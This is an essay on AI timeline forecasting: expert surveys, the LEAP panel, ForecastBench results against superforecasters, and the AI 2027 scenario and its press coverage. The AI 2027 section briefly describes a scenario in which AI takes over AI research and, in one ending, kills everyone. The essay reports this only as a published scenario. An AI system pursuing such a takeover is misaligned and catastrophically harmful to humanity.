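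The choice of average also affects the result. Müller and Bostrom's median 50% date was 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081, because a few people named years in the distant future. Averaging probabilities, as AI Impacts does, limits this problem, because someone who writes "the year 5000" can lower the mean probability for 2042 only by their own small share. But a confident minority can still shift the mean a lot. If three researchers give 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%.

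Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and changed several of these choices at once. He treated tasks and occupations as two descriptions of the same event, replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves, and used the median instead of the average.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
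| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

One journalist could therefore report a 50% chance by 2047 and another a 20% chance by 2048, both from the same survey. The year 2843 is mostly a product of the method, which extends fitted curves centuries beyond the dates that most respondents had in mind, and nobody should treat it as a forecast.

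Adamczewski's method has its own drawbacks. If 30% of researchers became certain that the machines would arrive within five years, the median might hardly move. Merging the two questions is also right only if they concern the same event. Still, 2073 uses the answers about occupations, which a headline of 2047 leaves out. The safest way to report the survey is to give both original dates, with the wording of the question behind each.

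### The mathematics milestone

The survey also covers narrower achievements, one of which may already have happened. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, "like a Millennium problem", until about 2054 (the Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven). Todd is paraphrasing the milestone, which VentureBeat's list from the 2023 edition gives as "solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", with a median of 27 years, or about 2050.

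The plural "problems" could mean that solving one is not enough, though most readers would presumably accept a single Millennium problem. The item also doesn't specify how much human help the AI may have. Its test of success is generous, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year.

In the headline result, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042, yet they expected a major open problem to remain unsolved until 2054. The two forecasts could both be right if the problem is so hard that even machines better than human mathematicians would need a decade to solve it. More likely, the respondents answered each question separately and never compared the two.

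Three sets of results from 2026 bear on the forecast, and mathematicians have checked them to different degrees:

- OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd says AI "seems to have" solved it and notes that formal validation could take several years.
- By October, OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors.
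- The Riemann proof from Anthropic had passed the main independent checks by the end of November, but the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

The Riemann proof is the easiest of these to trust because it is written in Lean, so people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof uses no hidden assumptions. But a person and an AI produced it together, so a strict judge might not credit it to AI alone.

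The forecast is wrong if either Millennium proof holds up and meets the forecast's criteria. Suppose someone gives the Navier–Stokes solution an 80% chance of holding up and the Riemann proof 90%. Errors in the two should be nearly independent, because they come from different companies and concern different mathematics. The chance that at least one holds up is then about 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98%. That person should therefore treat the 2054 date as very probably about 28 years too late, without claiming that anyone has officially confirmed this.

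A median of 2054 still allows some chance of the event happening by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 4.5% by the end of 2026 and 6.7% by the end of 2027. Todd's own forecast, which he calls "woefully off", was 7% by December 2027, so he did no better than the survey. A forecast of 4.5% gets a Brier score of 0.91 if the event happens. In a separate 2025 survey, however, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also covers, a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only about 30%.

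### Who answers

For the December 2024 edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and removed the people it had invited by mistake. The response rate had been 15% the year before, which AI Impacts defends in its *FAQ* by comparing it with 4% for another large survey.

A low response rate can skew a survey's results even if other surveys did worse. If the 10% who replied give an average probability of 50% by 2042, and the 90% who didn't would have given 40%, the average for everyone is 41%, which is much closer to the figure for the people who never answered. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about characteristics such as career stage. That comparison doesn't show whether people who worry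 about AI, or are excited by it, were more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 edition may have been biased towards alarm.

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, pointed out that even if non-response made the absolute numbers unreliable, it would distort comparisons between questions less. This is especially true of the framing effects, because the same kinds of people answered both forms of the question. Non-response therefore can't explain the difference between a median of 40 years and a probability of 30%.

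The choice of whom to invite introduces another bias, probably in the opposite direction from the one Scientific American feared. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those in universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies. A sample with more company staff would therefore probably have given an earlier date than 2042. It is less clear that the earlier date would have been better, because company staff know about unpublished systems but also have money and reputations that depend on fast progress.

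### Whether researchers can date milestones

Building AI systems and forecasting when they will reach a milestone are different skills. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 edition, cautions that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. People usually learn to judge probabilities from quick, repeated feedback, as weather forecasters do, but a researcher who predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2042 gets no feedback for years.

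In their 2012 review *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s, for signs of skill. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed. If knowledge of AI had helped, the experts would probably have agreed with each other more, or at least differed from everyone else.

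The latest headline date, 2042, falls inside the same suspicious range, since it was 18 years away when researchers answered. But in AI Impacts' surveys, the 50% date has drawn closer instead of always staying 20 years off. It was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it looks much more like a response to evidence than a habit of picking a comfortable distance. It also shows how little the 2022 respondents had foreseen, since the date moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

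Some of the apparent change could come from different people answering each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tested this in 2019 by resurveying some of the 2016 respondents along with new ones. The new respondents held similar views to the 2016 sample. The resurveyed group's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, in the opposite direction to the later surveys, but the group was so small that the shift could be due to chance. Surveying the same people each time avoids this problem if the group is large enough.

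Researchers' record on the few milestones that have come due is mixed, but their forecasts were more often too late than too early. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do that by 2023. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, which systems that write most of Anthropic's code can presumably do already. These forecasts were off by a few years, on tasks that AI was close to managing, compared with 28 years for the Millennium problems. Researchers may be fairly good at predicting the next few years of engineering and much worse at dating achievements that seem to need genius. If so, the 2042 forecast belongs with the second kind, but it is harder to predict whether it is too early or too late, because "every task" also includes physical work such as fixing a leaking pipe, and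 a proof about prime numbers is little evidence that a robot can do that.

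## A standing panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to avoid some of the problems of AI Impacts' surveys with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members answer a new survey about once a month, some questions resolve within months, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. The surveys began in June 2025, and the institute launched the panel publicly that November with results from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel will run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

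### Who answers, and in what form

The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. Superforecasters are paid half as much as the experts.

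Few of the people on the institute's lists took part, including only 57 of 1,640 industry professionals. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for any differences in opinion between the company staff who answered and those who declined.

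For a yes-or-no event, each panellist gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, each panellist usually gives three numbers: a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The median expert's answers were 9%, 18% and 28%, which means a one-in-four chance that the share will be at most 9%, an even chance that it will exceed 18%, and a one-in-four chance that it will exceed 28%.

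The institute's headline figure is the median of all participants' middle estimates. For questions that divide 100% among several scenarios, it uses averages instead, because the medians might not add up to 100%.

To separate the experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement with each other, the institute fits a curve to each expert's three numbers and averages the curves into one pooled distribution. It then splits the spread of that distribution with a standard formula:

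total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one forecaster expects 10% and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average individual variance is 25 and the variance of the two means is 100, so disagreement accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the total variance. Disagreement accounted for 47% on the question about working hours, and for an average of 51% across all questions of this kind. The experts' own uncertainty therefore contributes about as much as their disagreement, and an expert who knew everyone else's forecasts would still be unsure about the answer. The pooled distribution describes what the panel believes, but Murphy and colleagues warn that it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since averaging well-calibrated distributions can produce a badly calibrated one.

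Asking the same people again also separates genuine updating from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 panellists who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

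A change in who answered can't explain those increases. But while 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Most of this movement cancelled out, so one panellist's two answers are very weak evidence of which way expert opinion was heading.

### The forecasts so far

Todd, a member of the panel, uses several of its questions in his comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems like those that might take a PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro Hard is a set of difficult programming problems. The 80% time horizon comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it times human experts on each task and fits a curve to the AI system's successes and failures.

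| Question | Median forecasts | Todd's own forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score by the end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
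| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | "Most" forecasters 4% | | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecasts were the least accurate. The record stood at 19% when the panel first answered, and it passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Todd's forecast of 97% by 2030 may well turn out right, but he had also expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

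The programming result is less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, already matching the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps because the test's problems change every quarter. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

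Only METR's figure had not clearly passed the medians. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That horizon was just above the public's median and just below the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The institute also asked when the same horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' two forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight hours by 2030 means doubling only about every three years. Either the experts expected this slowdown to begin at the start of 2027, or they adjusted the near forecast to the latest trend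 without updating the distant one, which reflected their general view of AI.

### A low median and a missed range

Half of a good forecaster's medians should turn out too low. If the share of working hours in 2030 is 25%, the median expert's forecast of 18% will have been too low, but the outcome will be within the range of 9% to 28%. Even an outcome of 35% wouldn't show that the range was too narrow, because outcomes should fall outside a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile half the time.

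Todd says that three of his five forecasts are within his intervals so far and that the two misses were much too low. The misses must be the two benchmarks, since he describes the other three forecasts as on track or within his range. If he gave 50% intervals, two misses in five is about what he should expect. If he gave 90% intervals, he should suspect overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five only about 8% of the time.

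About fifteen questions in Nicholas Carlini's public quiz ask for 90% ranges, which directly tests whether readers know how far off their guesses could be. A well-calibrated reader should miss one or two. If the questions were independent, such a reader would miss four or more only about one time in eighteen. A reader whose "90%" ranges contained the answer only half the time would miss seven or eight, even if her best guess on every question was excellent.

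A 90% range that reflects a forecaster's real uncertainty is often very wide. A forecaster whose 25th and 75th percentiles for AI-assisted work are 9% and 28% should give a 90% range of roughly 4% to 63%, assuming that being wrong by a given factor is equally likely in either direction. Many people would find that too vague and write something like 10% to 30% instead, which looks more expert but is much more likely to miss.

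Todd says he had not fully appreciated that when a benchmark score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who has just seen a score rise by two points and allows for at most twice that rise next time will set the top of her range far too low.

But questions about AI are seldom independent, so a reader who missed six of Carlini's ranges might have made only one mistake. The panel's results have the same weakness. On four of the five questions in the table, the outcome is above the median for every group listed. With well-placed medians, the chance of all four outcomes being above them would be one in sixteen if the questions were independent and one in two if a single cause drove them all. The actual chance is somewhere in between, since revenue and office use depend on more than test scores.

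People's forecasts on different AI questions are also correlated. In its separate survey about 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Its forecasters predicted too high a score on one benchmark, and Epoch AI thought they should not change their views much because of that either.

The timing of the comparison also exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. The best score by the end of 2030 can only rise, so we can prove in 2026 that a forecast was too low, but we can't prove that one was too high until 2030 is over. Any early list of results on such questions will therefore consist mostly of underestimates. Of the five questions in the table, only the one about work tasks had reached its deadline by December 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth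 by now. The forecast of 75% for 2030 was still too low, since the score reached 94% in 2026, but these points are a reason not to assume that the panel's other forecasts are too low by the same amount.

### An 80% chance, and a median of 2050

In the eighth survey, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. For superforecasters the figures were 80% and 2047.

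The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and leaves out the 20% chance that they won't. Multiplying the conditional forecast for a given year by 0.8 gives the overall probability, which is 40% for 2050.

| By the end of | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
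| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is around 2057. Leaving out the condition makes the forecast about seven years too early.

Even the 40% is only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give 60%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90% in some order. The medians are always 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the panellists' conditional chances are 50%, 20% and 90% respectively, their overall chances are 30%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 30%. If they are 20%, 90% and 50% instead, the overall chances are 12%, 72% and 48%, with a median of 48%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each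 panellist's two numbers before taking the median.

For the event to occur, an AI system that people can buy must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the event. Shane Legg's 65% probability of "minimal AGI" before 2028 is for a much easier standard, so he and the panel disagree less than they appear to from the dates alone.

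The forecast is also about what panellists will say, not directly about whether AGI will exist. This difference can matter a lot. For an earlier question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone could answer 23% because they are certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens.

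In titotal's example, a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should then put the chance that the panel picks "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, well above her 23% for rapid progress itself. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too, since the text was three and a half pages long.

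The institute corrected its report and defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that somebody has to settle the question in 2030 and that forecasts can be scored against a panel's verdict but not against "was progress rapid?" This is a good reason to ask such a question, but it would have been better to ask for the panellists' own views as well, as titotal suggests. The AGI question is clearer because it asks for a probability, but a panellist who expects her colleagues to keep raising their standard for AGI could still answer 80% while being almost sure that AGI will exist.

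### When will AI match the superforecasters?

One of the panel's questions was about forecasting itself. The institute also runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't have been in their training data. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute compares the AI systems' forecasts with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024.

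Predictions of when AI will match the best human forecasters have differed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In the panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the median predicted date for AI to beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

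The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". The post left out a passage from the full report in which many forecasters explained that an early win for AI wouldn't mean much. The test had many questions where access to data matters more than judgement, and the human score dated from 2024. The test also accepted new AI systems every two weeks, so, as one respondent wrote, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

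The institute correctly reported that superforecasters gave the earliest date, but Good Judgment's complaint is fair. A person can be confident that AI will soon get a certain score and still doubt that the score measures what its name suggests.

Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question in April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up, with several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, a company whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the questions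 from markets.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI victory, so someone who had forecast when AI would "beat" the superforecasters could dispute whether that had happened.

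Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the comparison itself. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier experiments had found to be more accurate. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, were ones that a database can help answer. The AI systems might also have been copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown along with the questions.

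Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters held their forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Compared with a market forecast of 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour is less than 1.1. If their forecast had been wrong, the penalty under a logarithmic score would have been infinite.

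A month later, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the copying objection on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. Dominus compared each forecaster's score with the score it would have got by submitting the market price it saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Among hundreds of entries, a few will beat the price by luck, and once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better.

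Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had already singled out both, so there is some reason to take their results more seriously than those of two entries that Dominus had picked from 527 afterwards. The table gives scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecasts of market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
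|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

So most of the AI systems' apparent skill on these questions comes from the market price, and the typical system's adjustments make its forecast less accurate than the price alone. But this is a poor argument for preferring humans to Cassi's system, because the superforecasters also saw market prices, and at least one of them wrote that the current price was about right.

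The humans' score also rests on only 57 resolved market questions, on which their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. AI systems answered up to 3,076 other market questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. This adjustment is not ideal for tracking scores over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed.

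The evidence supports the claim that the best AI system is about as good as the median of a group of superforecasters who work alone and answer once, but it doesn't show that AI can match a team that keeps updating its forecasts. In July the institute said it would run a new round with superforecasters in the autumn, which should at least replace the two-year-old baseline. By November Astral Codex Ten described the matter as settled for ordinary questions, and wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench and in a Metaculus tournament. If that is right, the panel's median dates were too late by at least two years among superforecasters, four among experts and seven among the public.

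### What AI forecasters still do less well

Most of these tests use questions about whether something will happen in the next few weeks or months. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another, which requires conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The specialists who spoke to the blog expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of a typical intelligent person.

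One type of forecasting mistake can be detected before the outcome is known. If an AI system gives an event a 30% chance overall, but 50% if a certain law passes and 40% if it doesn't, the three numbers are inconsistent, because the overall chance has to lie between 40% and 50%. A conditional forecast that passes this check can still be inaccurate.

Causal questions are harder still. To estimate whether an opposition victory would cause a recession, an AI system could forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances, such as whether the economy was already weak. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but software could forecast them all, though it would cost more. Testing the answers is difficult because nobody can rerun history. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload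 a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Long-range forecasts take just as long to check whether AI systems or AI researchers make them. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September.

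Some specialists told Astral Codex Ten that there may be nothing to fix. They regard the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated failure of the kind that even good forecasters sometimes have. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly works badly for AI, and that this is why people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, have done better. Only the second explanation is a reason to expect the panel's medians for 2027 to be too low again.

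The institute's staff said that it doesn't help to tell an AI forecaster to assume that the people with the shortest timelines are right, and then ask it about everything else. The system just raises its numbers on every question about AI, without working out what else would have to be true.

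## AI 2027: a scenario read as a prediction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is one of the best-known forecasters with short timelines. In April 2025 his research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, then takes over AI research, and by the end of 2027 is far more intelligent than any human. The story has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. JD Vance, the American vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview that May, and the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article.

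AI 2027 tells a story its authors thought was plausible, but their median dates for AGI were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The title came from Kokotajlo's median in January 2024, which was 2027, when the group began the first draft. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, when the story was nearly finished and changing its dates would have been a lot of work. The authors still thought 2027 was at or close to the most likely year.

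### Three dates from one forecast

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, distinguishes three numbers that readers had confused: the modal year, the median date, and the date a forecasting model gives when every input is set to its median. The group's models have many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI systems' time horizons double. To get a median date, the group runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and finds the middle result. Running it once with every input at its median is quicker but can give a very different date.

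A small example shows how all three can differ. Suppose that at the start of 2025 an AI milestone requires two more pieces of research, and the second can't begin until the first is finished. Each has a 40% chance of taking one year, 30% of taking two, 20% of taking five and 10% of taking ten, independently of the other. Adding up the combinations gives these chances:

| Milestone arrives at the end of | Chance | Running total |
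|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| 2027 | 24% | 40% |
| 2028 | 9% | 49% |
| 2030 | 16% | 65% |
| 2031 | 12% | 77% |
| 2034 or later | 23% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027. Each piece of research has a median duration of two years, so a model with both inputs at their medians gives the end of 2028. The cumulative probability is only 49% by then, so the median date is the end of 2030. It is later because research can take eight years longer than its median duration but only one year less.

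If a forecaster published "2027" one year and "2030" the next, a journalist could reasonably report a three-year delay, even if the underlying forecast hadn't changed.

### Why the story was unlikely to come true

*AI 2027* covers about 33 months. Suppose each month's events have a 90% chance of happening as described, provided the earlier months also went as described. The whole story then has a probability of 0.9³³, or about 3%. At 95% a month, it is about 18%. The later months should have better odds than the earlier ones, because if the first year went as described, AI progress is probably fast. Even so, adding detail can only lower a story's probability, even when it makes the story more convincing.

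The story could still be more likely than any other equally detailed story. If each month has a 90% chance of going as described, a version in which one month goes differently is at most a ninth as likely as the original. But there are so many other versions that together they account for nearly all the probability.

A story made of the most likely steps also tends to run too fast. In the example above, the most likely duration for each piece of research is one year. A story that used those durations would put the milestone at the end of 2026, before all three dates. Lifland says the group partly chose what seemed most likely at each point, but also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible, since real events include surprises.

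None of this refutes the main claim of "AI 2027", that superintelligence might arrive soon enough to need preparing for. The claim could be true even if most of the scenario's details turned out wrong.

### What the newspapers compared

In December 2025 the group released a new model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reprinted the Guardian's version. The AI Futures Project replied in January with a list of errors:

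| Outlet | Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Compared the old modal year with the new model's date at median inputs | Presented Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Inc. | Yes | | |

The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median.

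The trade press also made this comparison. TechCentral.ie reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. In Japan, 一色 gave the new model's dates as May 2031 and July 2034 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* and described a delay of about four years, but warned that the dates were only representative values.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's had moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. Kokotajlo's most likely single year had hardly moved and was now 2028. The newspapers were right that the two had become less worried about the next two years, but they exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's view.

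The team accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they hadn't reported their old medians or new modal years prominently. Their website had also displayed results from Lifland's inputs by default. They had noted this on the page, but readers who knew the project through Kokotajlo could easily miss it. The team switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. A better explanation might not have prevented the comparison, since Antena 3 made it in a summary that also mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team expected later dates.

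### How the medians moved

The forecasts cover several milestones, and some of the confusion about them comes from mixing these up. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2025 model used a slightly harder version of the automated coder milestone, called a superhuman coder.

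The table gives the two men's medians for AGI. The earliest entries are Kokotajlo's rough reconstructions from other forecasts, and the April 2026 dates come from the authors' statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
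| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

From 2021 to April 2025, every change Lifland made to his forecast moved it to an earlier date, which suggests that he was updating too slowly. He says he started out believing that people who work on AI are biased towards short timelines. In 2022 he admitted that he, like the forecasters in that year's tournament, had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038 and then 2035, but thinks spending time around people with shorter timelines had some effect.

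Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later in 2025. Kokotajlo moved his to 2028 in February because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI that did well on benchmarks would still have several gaps to close before it could replace programmers. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, who had just lengthened his own timelines. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting errors in the 2025 model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and then to 2035 because of early results from the new model.

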